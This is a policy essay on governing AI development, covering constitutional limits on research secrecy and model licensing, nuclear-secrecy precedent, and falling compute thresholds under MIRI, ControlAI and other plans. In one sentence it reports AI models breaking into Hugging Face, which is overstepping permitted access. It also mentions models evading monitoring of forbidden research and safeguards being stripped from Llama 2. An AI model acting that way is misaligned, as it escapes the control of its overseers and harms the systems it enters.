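*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would uphold a law that classified AI research as secret, or one that required a licence to release a model. Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis. Joining a treaty wouldn't protect such laws from a constitutional challenge, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

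Mark and Scher start with a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as an academic project. American arms-export rules required a licence for such software, and he argued that they stopped him from teaching or publishing his work. A federal court sided with him in 1996, and in 1999 an appeals court also protected his source code, the version programmers read and write. Mark and Scher interpret the ruling as leaving object code, the machine-readable version, unprotected because it gives instructions to a computer and doesn't convey ideas to people.

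Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. People write training algorithms in languages such as Python, teach them to graduate students and discuss them with colleagues, so the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. Nobody discusses a model's weights one by one, and the weights mainly tell a machine what to do, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code and think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and they advise lawmakers to plan for strong protection anyway.

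A law that kept AI research secret would impose a prior restraint, which is a ban before publication rather than a punishment afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They found no clear precedent for a ban based on a speculative risk, even the risk of extinction, and noted that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power.

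AI systems have caused more trouble since the paper came out in September 2025. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But a court would still ask what damage a particular paper was about to cause, and MIRI's reasons for restricting research don't answer that question well. Gradual progress comes from many papers, few of which would be disastrous alone. A breakthrough might meet the standard, but officials would have to recognise its importance before anyone published it. Mark and Scher advise against blanket research bans for this reason.

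They are more optimistic about licences for open release. If courts decided that releasing a model was speech, they would probably treat the licence as an "administrative" prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful if the regulator has clear standards and decides promptly, the developer can go to court, and the government has to justify any refusal.

If the licence depended on what a model could say, such as how to make a biological weapon, the government would also need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Otherwise, it would need only an important reason and a rule substantially related to that reason. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important reasons, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify too.

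Mark and Scher argue that a licence could pass even the stricter test, citing a 2010 Supreme Court decision. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach conflict resolution to two groups the US government had designated as terrorist organisations. The Court allowed the government to forbid this without proof that either group was about to attack the United States, because even peaceful help could support a group's violence. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous open model would also give such groups resources they lack. They expect this argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

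If they are right, it would be easier under American law to stop a company from publishing weights than to stop a scientist from publishing an algorithm. MIRI's agreement, however, restricts the publication of research but not of weights.

According to Mark and Scher, the government would need a new law to introduce either system. Recent Supreme Court decisions require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it settles a question of great economic or political importance, and no agency has that permission for AI. Even with permission, a major new rule normally needs two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. An AI regulator might therefore take eight months to update a safety standard. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the regulator from these steps.

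### The nuclear-secrecy precedent

Scientists, rather than governments, started nuclear secrecy. From 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back research that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for key experiments.

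The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen or academic works it out. A 1954 law let scientists share nuclear research with industry to encourage civilian nuclear power, and the government has gradually declassified more of that research since.

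The one major court case about the doctrine was inconclusive. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that free-speech protection did not cover information destructive enough to end free speech altogether. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, then printed a letter that revealed the sources, and the government dropped the case. The doctrine remains law, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

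Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Secrecy may have contributed to this, but the scarcity of uranium and plutonium probably mattered more. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI development has much lower physical barriers. A secret training algorithm would be more useful to a thief than a secret bomb design, because the necessary hardware would be easier to get.

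Scher and colleagues also cite the American export rules on encryption, but these are a poor precedent for MIRI because Bernstein challenged them in court and the government stopped applying them to most encryption in 1996. A more encouraging example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. A similar agreement among AI researchers would raise no free-speech problem, although it wouldn't bind anyone who refused to join.

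### Objections to a research ban

MIRI's restrictions could slow down the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow. Researchers often use the same methods to make models safer and to make them more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, came partly from alignment research. It also made chatbots much more useful. The Research Controls division might ban an improved version of this method, or let researchers study it under monitoring. The September treaty would have allowed exemptions from its training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research in either version. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Slowing safety research would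 be a serious drawback, because the halt might not end until alignment research had succeeded.

Another objection is that leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a ban on publication would change little. Scher thinks this secrecy helps, because outsiders know only what the open-source community has worked out, which may be several months behind the frontier. But a valuable algorithm can be a small piece of knowledge that is hard to protect. Companies also publish some of the research that worries MIRI. Barnett cites recent papers from frontier developers on efficient training across separate sites, one of the subjects that Article VIII would restrict. A publication ban would probably affect open-weight developers the most, because companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have described their models in detailed papers.

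Somebody else might also rediscover a forbidden method. Scher replies that far fewer people would be looking, since most companies would obey the law and investors would withdraw. He guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's normal progress would take 10 to 100 years. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate. The history of nuclear secrecy supports both sides, since German physicists failed to rediscover the value of graphite, but suppressing the hydrogen bomb article became pointless despite the government's efforts.

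AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and the threat of prison can't deter them. This objection became more pressing in November 2026, when METR estimated that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts, so interviews with researchers would reveal little.

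Scher's partial answer is that governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. In monitored data centres, software could check whether a model was working on forbidden research, or chips could run only approved models. Governments could also try to prevent developers from training models that are good at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data. But Scher admits that users might disguise their work and that nobody can yet reliably measure the most a model can do. ControlAI's British bill would make automated AI research an offence.

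Open weights would make these controls much easier to avoid, because people could run a published model on unmonitored chips. Scher therefore suggests rules and international norms on releasing weights as one way to stop such models from spreading. MIRI's agreement needs a rule of this kind to keep its research ban effective if a model that can replace the researchers is released.

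## Lowering compute thresholds as algorithms improve

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve, so a government that wants to hold capability constant must keep lowering it. Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms are improving, and a limit such as MIRI's would work for years or only for months depending on the rate.

### The arithmetic of a falling threshold

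Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. To hold capability constant for t years, a regulator must lower the original threshold T to

T / g^t

Scher and colleagues use g = 3 in MIRI's agreement. They take the figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of English text. The paper fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as adding parameters and training data, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, a year, which people usually round up to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to g between 1.8 and 6.3.

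With g = 3, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold about every 2.1 years. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in October 2024, when ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, would take about 10^24 by late 2026. ControlAI's licensing threshold would then have to drop to the level of MIRI's ban to keep covering models of the same ability. By early 2031, 10^22 FLOP would be enough, and MIRI's agreement lets anyone use that much without approval.

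Small clusters would be enough well before then. Sixteen H100s, the largest group MIRI would leave unmonitored, would take about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP at half their peak speed. After two years of progress at this rate, they could train an equally capable model in about five months, and after 4.2 years in two weeks. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, but at this rate the limit would have to fall to eight in less than eight months.

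Home computers would take longer. One with a fifth of an H100's speed could perform 10^21 FLOP in about four months. If g stayed at 3, by early 2033 that would be enough compute to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2026.

That last date is the least certain, because Ho and colleagues warn against applying their trend to very small models. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they saw no gain that large in their data. Some methods that help large models do little for small ones.

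### Newer estimates

Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts g at about 6, with results from 1 to 50 depending on the model family used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method, and a final estimate of 20 that takes other evidence into account. In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range of 2 to 6.

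| Estimate of g | 10^24 FLOP becomes, after one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 10^23 | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 20 (MIRI) | 5 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 years |

MIRI's November 2025 agreement assumes a factor of 3, but a month later MIRI published the estimate of 20. If the later figure is right, a cap meant to hold capability at its November 2025 level should have fallen from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by now.

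### Why the estimates differ

The studies don't all measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues counted only improvements in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer estimates include at least some later gains, such as those from training a model to reason. They also include gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

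One source of better data is a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to leave distilled models out of its main calculation. MIRI includes them because it wants to measure "catch-up", or how soon somebody can match an existing model with less compute.

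Catch-up is the right measure for a regulator who wants to know when a small group could reproduce an existing ability. Open-weight releases probably speed it up, because the publisher can't stop anyone from using the model to generate training data, whereas Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A developer trying to go beyond every existing model has no stronger one to copy, so progress at the frontier may be slower. The frontier rate matters more for MIRI's main worry, that someone could build a superintelligence without breaking the compute limit.

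Efficiency gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the earlier LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a more than 20,000-fold gain. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale.

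If this is correct, much of the measured progress came from developers using the same few ideas in ever larger training runs. A compute cap would then itself slow algorithmic progress, so the threshold wouldn't have to fall as fast as the formula implies. This is good news for supporters of a cap, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale that matters. Epoch AI also points out that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger training runs do.

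The remaining disagreement comes from poor data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers often draw a trend through a handful of models. MIRI's estimates of how fast the compute needed falls ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold per year, depending on the level of ability. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the estimate was still 16× or 44× per year, depending on the average used. The reader withdrew that objection, agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

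A direct comparison of two Alibaba models also supports a high value for g. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. A regulator would be unwise to rely on any single number, but a plan that works only if g is 3 has little margin for error.

### Lowering the threshold by decision

The simplest way to keep compute thresholds up to date as algorithms improve is to let a regulator change them. ControlAI wants independent national regulators to use general intelligence benchmarks alongside compute thresholds, which would make the exact threshold matter less. The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 would have had states review the thresholds at least once a year.

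Under MIRI's agreement, the Technical Body monitors medium-sized training runs, so it would see if models of the same size became more capable from one year to the next, which would suggest that a limit had become too high. Its director could then lower the limits on both training and unmonitored chips for 30 days without the Council's approval.

At these rates, a threshold can become outdated while a regulator is revising it. Mark and Scher estimated that an American regulator might need eight months to update a safety standard. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.1 if g is 3, and by 7.4 if g is 20. A regulator could allow for this by setting each new threshold at the level it expects to need when the rule takes effect, but companies would complain, with some justification, that it was banning models based on a forecast.

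The alternative is to start with a wide margin. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. If that margin were a factor of 100, it would last a little over four years at g = 3 and 18 months at g = 20, as in the last column of the table.

Lower thresholds also apply only to future training. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a year later the regulator lowers the limit to 3.3 × 10^23. The new limit would prohibit training that model again, but anyone could still download it and use it to train smaller ones.

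### A schedule set in advance

A rule could instead set the threshold changes in advance. One proposal on LessWrong would require inspectors to be present at training runs above one threshold and forbid runs above a second, higher threshold by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause wouldn't bring a sudden jump in capability. A neutral board of international experts could vote quickly to lower the thresholds after a discovery that made training more efficient.

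This works better for a breakthrough like the transformer than for gradual progress. If many small improvements cut the necessary compute to a third each year, each discovery might seem too minor for a vote, and the daily increases would add to the problem. A schedule that lowered the thresholds unless a vote stopped it would fit the formula better. Companies could still plan ahead because they would know the thresholds years in advance.

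The proposal is stricter about which computation counts. A developer would have to add up all the computation used to make a model, including the computation behind any base model it started from and any model that generated its training data. Someone who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would therefore start with a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This closes the loophole for distillation, but the rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because a person who downloads one often can't find out which other models were used to train it.

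*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* also proposes a cap that rises in steps, so that development can continue carefully. Companies could train models of the next size only after alignment researchers had studied the current size and built tests for it. The paper acknowledges that this plan does not address risks from models trained with far less compute than the frontier. Better algorithms make these models more dangerous, and many of them have open weights.

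### Slowing the research instead

MIRI's restrictions on efficiency research would let the thresholds stay where they are for longer. If g would otherwise be 3 and progress is proportional to research effort, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in 2.1 years without the restrictions. It would take 21 years if they cut research to a tenth, which is the upper end of Scher's guess. Enforcement would have to be very good, because if half the research continued, the same fall would take only about four years.

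### What a count of training operations misses

Even a threshold lowered at exactly the right speed would measure only one source of capability. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that no research links that figure to catastrophic risk. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations.

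Models like o1 get better results when they use more computation to answer, and a limit on training compute doesn't count that computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists findings that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests, and that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. The owner of a closed model can limit how much computation it uses on each request, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can let it run for as long as their hardware and electricity budget allow.

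In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting running speed as well as training, which would cover this computation. A fixed speed limit would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve, so it would need its own version of the formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold each year, and attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

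Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate training data, or a failed run that a developer had to restart. A model that kept learning after release would raise a harder question, since all of its use might count as training. They report that the share of training compute spent after pre-training had grown from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. These questions can be answered, but a company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to choose answers that keep it under.

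Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds the same weakness in the EU's AI Act. The Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and a court would have to stretch that phrase to cover reasoning at run time. The largest training runs kept growing and have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although Caputo thought that developers might be close to the limit of what larger pre-training runs could achieve. Compute is still clearly related to capability at the frontier, but the objection to compute thresholds is much stronger for smaller models, where training methods and data can matter more than size. In a halt, a compute limit can therefore make dangerous training harder without guaranteeing that models below it are safe.

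### The effect on small developers

As a threshold falls, it covers developers who could not have afforded to cross the original one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If g is 3, so that the threshold falls by a factor of 3 each year, the cost of a training run exactly at the threshold would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. If such a run costs $1 million today, a run at the threshold four years from now would cost about $4,300. At that price, a ban would affect students and hobbyists, and a regulator would have to watch thousands of people instead of a few companies.

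Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related complaint, that fixed thresholds cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California's legislators tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that training cost at least $100 million. That kept small developers out, but it also meant the law would permit more capable models each year.

Raising and lowering the compute threshold serve different aims. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading companies should raise it over time. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to about 10^27 after three years to cover the same part of the industry. A regulator who believes that a certain level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands must lower the threshold as algorithms improve. No single threshold can serve both aims, and a licensing law that doesn't state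 its aim makes disputes over each revision likely.

### Triggers based on capability or company size

A capability trigger doesn't need the formula, because it covers any model that passes a test, however little compute was used to train it. ControlAI's trigger, which compares models with remote workers, is one example, and PauseAI would include any model that its developer expects to exceed GPT-4. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

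Developers can measure most abilities only after at least some training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to test for them. A capability trigger therefore suits a rule about release better than a ban on training. For open weights, a regulator could require tests before publication, although methods developed later could still make the results out of date.

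Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies based on how much they spend each year on AI research or on computing. In the United States this would cover perhaps five to ten firms, and small developers would be exempt until their spending reached the threshold. The rules would apply to all of a covered firm's models, so they would include o1-mini as well as o1. A regulator could also examine matters outside the scope of any model-based rule, such as how a company protects a secret algorithm or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

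This is a sensible way to supervise frontier developers, and a spending threshold would need fewer technical revisions than a compute threshold. But it would do little about the danger that makes MIRI want lower limits, because better algorithms eventually let a group with a small budget train a model that once only a large company could train. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes downloaded models would also be exempt. A government could supervise the largest companies and also set a compute limit for everyone, but it would still have to decide how quickly to lower that limit.

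## Which open models each plan would leave lawful

The plans would treat the same open-weight models very differently. Training DeepSeek-R1 again from scratch would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the 10^25 FLOP at which ControlAI would require a training licence, but above the 10^24 FLOP limit beyond which MIRI would ban the run outright. Under either plan, someone who has already downloaded R1 could probably keep using it.

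Whether an open model would remain lawful therefore depends on its size and on whether a person wants to train it, publish it, run a copy they have already downloaded, or fine-tune that copy.

### Four models under five plans

Scher and colleagues put the training compute of R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure is 3.8 × 10^25, according to *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. The smallest example is a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which a good home computer can run. By the usual formula, its training takes

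6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

In the table, "stated" means the plan's rules give the answer directly, "inferred" means the answer depends on interpreting them, and "silent" means the plan has no rule on the point. "Fine-tuning" means a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP.

| Act | ControlAI's 2025 briefs | ControlAI's British bill | MIRI's agreement | PauseAI's 2024 proposal | Sanders and Casar's bill |
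|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the 8-billion-parameter model | No training licence (stated) | Lawful with precautions (inferred) | Approval needed (stated) | Approval needed (stated) | Outside the pause (inferred) |
| Train DeepSeek-R1 | No training licence (stated) | Depends on its skills (inferred) | Ban (stated) | Ban without a safety guarantee (inferred) | Outside the pause, but the precursor ban may apply (inferred) |
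| Train gpt-oss-120B | No training licence (stated) | Depends on its skills (inferred) | Ban (stated) | Ban without a safety guarantee (inferred) | Outside the pause, but the precursor ban may apply (inferred) |
| Train Llama 3.1 405B | Training licence needed (stated) | Depends on its skills (inferred) | Ban (stated) | Ban without a safety guarantee (stated) | Pause, then approval (stated) |
| Publish the weights | Silent | Usually lawful (inferred) | Silent | Approval needed if publishing is deployment (inferred) | Approval needed for Llama 3.1 405B (inferred) |
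| Run a downloaded copy | Silent | Lawful (inferred) | Lawful (stated) | Silent | Ban if it has a precursor characteristic (stated) |
| Fine-tune a downloaded copy | No licence (inferred) | Lawful unless it improves a precursor skill (inferred) | Lawful (stated) | Approval needed if fine-tuning is a training run (inferred) | Pause for Llama 3.1 405B (inferred) |

ControlAI's training licence would affect only the largest of the four models, while MIRI's plan would ban three of them. PauseAI sets the same compute limit as ControlAI but also covers any model that its developer expects to exceed GPT-4, so its treatment of R1 and gpt-oss-120B is closer to MIRI's. DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and V3 had already beaten GPT-4's score on MMLU.

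The plans also differ on the 8-billion-parameter model. ControlAI would let anyone train it without a training licence, while PauseAI and MIRI would require approval. A developer who trained it on 21 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would cross MIRI's limit and could not get ordinary approval.

ControlAI's compute licence narrows this gap a little. The 8-billion-parameter model would take about seven months to train in the largest data centre that could operate without a licence, running at 40% of peak speed, and R1 would take more than three years. R1's developer would therefore almost certainly use a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to verify the developer's identity. But the developer wouldn't need a training licence, so the operator couldn't refuse the run for lack of one.

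There is no compute figure for GLM-5.3, the leading open model of October 2026, so it can't be placed exactly, but the formula shows roughly where large new models fall. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters would pass MIRI's limit after about 4 trillion training tokens and ControlAI's after about 42 trillion. A new open model of that size would almost certainly exceed MIRI's limit, since DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and it could fall on either side of ControlAI's.

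### Publishing, running and fine-tuning

Most of the plans focus on training and contain little about the other three acts. The model bill that the Center for AI Policy published in April 2024 is an exception. According to the clause-by-clause review in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024), it would require four separate permits for "high-concern" systems, covering the hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment. A permit to hold one set of weights would not cover any other set.

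Regulators would score an application to hold weights partly on whether the applicant knew its customers' identities, guarded against theft and gave access only to people with permits. A developer that published the weights online could do none of these. To get a deployment permit, it would also have to explain how it would prevent dangerous fine-tuning and shut the system down if necessary. The bill exempts open-source developers from application fees, but they would have little chance of getting the permits.

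Mowshowitz, who supports regulating frontier AI, thinks this follows from the nature of open weights. He asks how such models could possibly fit the criteria a regulator needs. The bill is harsh on open release, but a developer could work out its legal position before spending money on a model, which is hard to do from ControlAI's briefs.

The plan from Scher and colleagues most clearly permits running a downloaded copy, and the one from Sanders and Casar most clearly prohibits it. Under the American bill, the 8-billion-parameter model would probably be safe to keep, but keeping a strong hacking model such as GLM-5.3 would be riskier.

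Read literally, ControlAI's briefs would require a company to get an application licence to fine-tune a model trained under the new law, but not to fine-tune an equally capable model trained before it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, before any licence existed, so it is not "a licensed model", and nobody would need an application licence to fine-tune it. ControlAI may not have intended this. A regulator could require licences for old models too, but it would then have to decide who should apply on behalf of a model that thousands of people already hold.

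### Why the authors accept exemptions

Existing models are exempt mainly because nobody can recall published weights. The Center for AI Policy reached this conclusion separately from MIRI, and its 2024 bill has a "grandfather clause" exempting systems that exist when the law takes effect.

A clear starting date also makes a ban easier to defend under American law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that due process would require the government to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A company would have a much stronger complaint if Congress banned a model after the company had lawfully spent $100 million on it than if Congress had forbidden the training in advance.

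**Narrow systems** are exempt because, in MIRI's view, they bring benefits without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. MIRI's definition of AI is so wide that Scher and colleagues say it may need refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Under the September treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, exempting a larger narrow system needed a two-thirds vote of the 15-member Executive Council. In the November version, the director-general judges what is safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. This is quicker but gives one official a great deal of discretion.

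The Center for AI Policy's bill has a "fast track" for narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators, with an application form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objects that the decision should depend more on what the underlying system can do than on how the applicant plans to use it. This objection matters more when the weights are public, because a company could honestly describe a general language model as a recommendation engine for its shop, but anyone who downloaded the model could use it for something else. The exemption would be safe for a model like AlphaFold, which has no general abilities.

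ControlAI faces a similar problem with the precursors to superintelligence. It notes in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* that these often have legitimate uses, which is a reason to restrict them rather than ban them.

**Small training runs** are exempt partly because they are thought to be harmless and partly because regulators have limited time. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, though they warn that better algorithms could change this. They also wanted a limit that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident. A critic of the Center for AI Policy argued that a regulator with too wide a remit would receive thousands of applications for obviously harmless models. Officials would either examine each one and make themselves hated or approve nearly everything without looking, so a dangerous application would get no more attention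 than the rest.

### The dispute over Llama 2

The Center for AI Policy learned how hard it is to write such an exemption soon after it opened in 2023. In its launch announcement on LessWrong, the Center proposed a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license "frontier" AI. Under its published criteria, a model would have counted as frontier if it scored 70% on MMLU or was trained on more than a trillion tokens. The Center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

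Critics quickly pointed out that the criteria covered a large share of open models. Meta's Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%, just below the 70% threshold, but dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above it. A search of Hugging Face for "Llama-2" returned 3,276 models, and one critic expected each of them to need government review. The token criterion covered even more models, including nearly every version of Llama, along with Falcon, Qwen, StarCoder and several other open families.

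The announcement's author agreed that probably none of the existing models could cause a catastrophe, but gave two reasons for setting the line so low. Regulating anything weaker than Llama 2 would achieve little, because people could simply use Llama 2. And if governments ever stopped AI progress worldwide, somebody might try to continue it by building on the best open model, so the government needed the power to keep that model from getting better. The author also stressed that the criteria defined which models the regulator would have authority over, and that it would quickly clear the harmless ones.

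That reasoning explains the test score but not the token count. Developers often train small models on a great deal of text because small models are cheap to run. Training a model with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI would require approval. The Center would have required a licence for a slightly longer version of this run, so its rule was stricter on some small models than MIRI's proposed treaty, which is intended to halt AI development.

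In response to the criticism, the Center dropped the token criterion, promised to exempt existing open models, and said it planned a lower tier in which developers would only have to report. It also reworded its assurance to admit that the proposal would affect people who worked with the leading companies' models. One critic replied that this still understated the effect, since people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times.

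But exempting existing models would not have resolved the dispute. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned after the law took effect would count as a new model. If it scored 70.1%, it would need a licence, while anyone could still use the original, which scored 1.2 percentage points lower, without one. The Center could hardly exempt all such versions, because it wanted to control improvements to the best open model. An exemption for a popular open model has to specify how much people may change it, as MIRI's later limit on further training does.

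The 2024 bill largely avoided this problem by starting with compute. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially face no restrictions. The largest Llama 2 model would have been exempt, since training its 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers who used more compute would have to register their training plans and test their models monthly. If a model scored 80% on any of several specified benchmarks, they would have to stop training and seek a permit. R1 and gpt-oss-120B would start in this middle tier. So would Llama 3.1 405B, which the Center for AI Policy placed below the 10^26 FLOP level that would trigger a full licence application.

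Mowshowitz still thought the 10^24 threshold should have been higher. The Center kept revising the proposal, and the outline in its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. Private auditors might process applications faster than a government office, but somebody would still have to decide which fine-tuned models needed an audit.

### Improving an exempt model

An exemption for existing models assumes that their capabilities will stay roughly the same, which is doubtful for open models. The Center for AI Policy criticised Meta for apparently testing only the safest version of Llama 3.1 for catastrophic risks, even though others had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. Fine-tuning can also add abilities long after release, as the 2025 work on reasoning showed. In a LessWrong discussion of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*,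 one reader suggested that developers should stop publishing before models can do AI research on their own. Another replied that this would be insufficient because abilities can be added after release.

MIRI's agreement would allow a great deal of such fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.1 405B once on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and a person could do that 400 times before needing approval. But repeating DeepSeek's own work would be illegal. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10^24 in total, which suggests that turning V3 into R1 took several times the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI would allow for modifying an existing model. A developer could still copy DeepSeek's results into another open model with little compute.

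Some improvements don't change the weights. Scher and colleagues warn that a newly discovered way of prompting an old model could make it much better at an important task. They want the Technical Body to watch for this, but the article that lets it demand tests covers only models that developers train under the agreement. This hardly matters for open models, which the Technical Body could download and test like anyone else, but it would need the owner's help to test old closed models.

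The Technical Body would have few options even if a test result were worrying. It could lower the limits on further training, which wouldn't affect prompting, or try to restrict how people run the model, though the agreement has no rule for that. The phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's definition helps close this gap, but an ordinary owner can't know what other people will discover about a model next year. A fairer rule would let the regulator publish a list of specific models that people may no longer use.

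### Adding up small runs

Developers could avoid ControlAI's licensing threshold by dividing the training between them, as they could with MIRI's limit on further training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and a second company continues the training with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be nearly twice the compute at which ControlAI would require a licence, but neither company would need one if the regulator counted only the compute each used itself.

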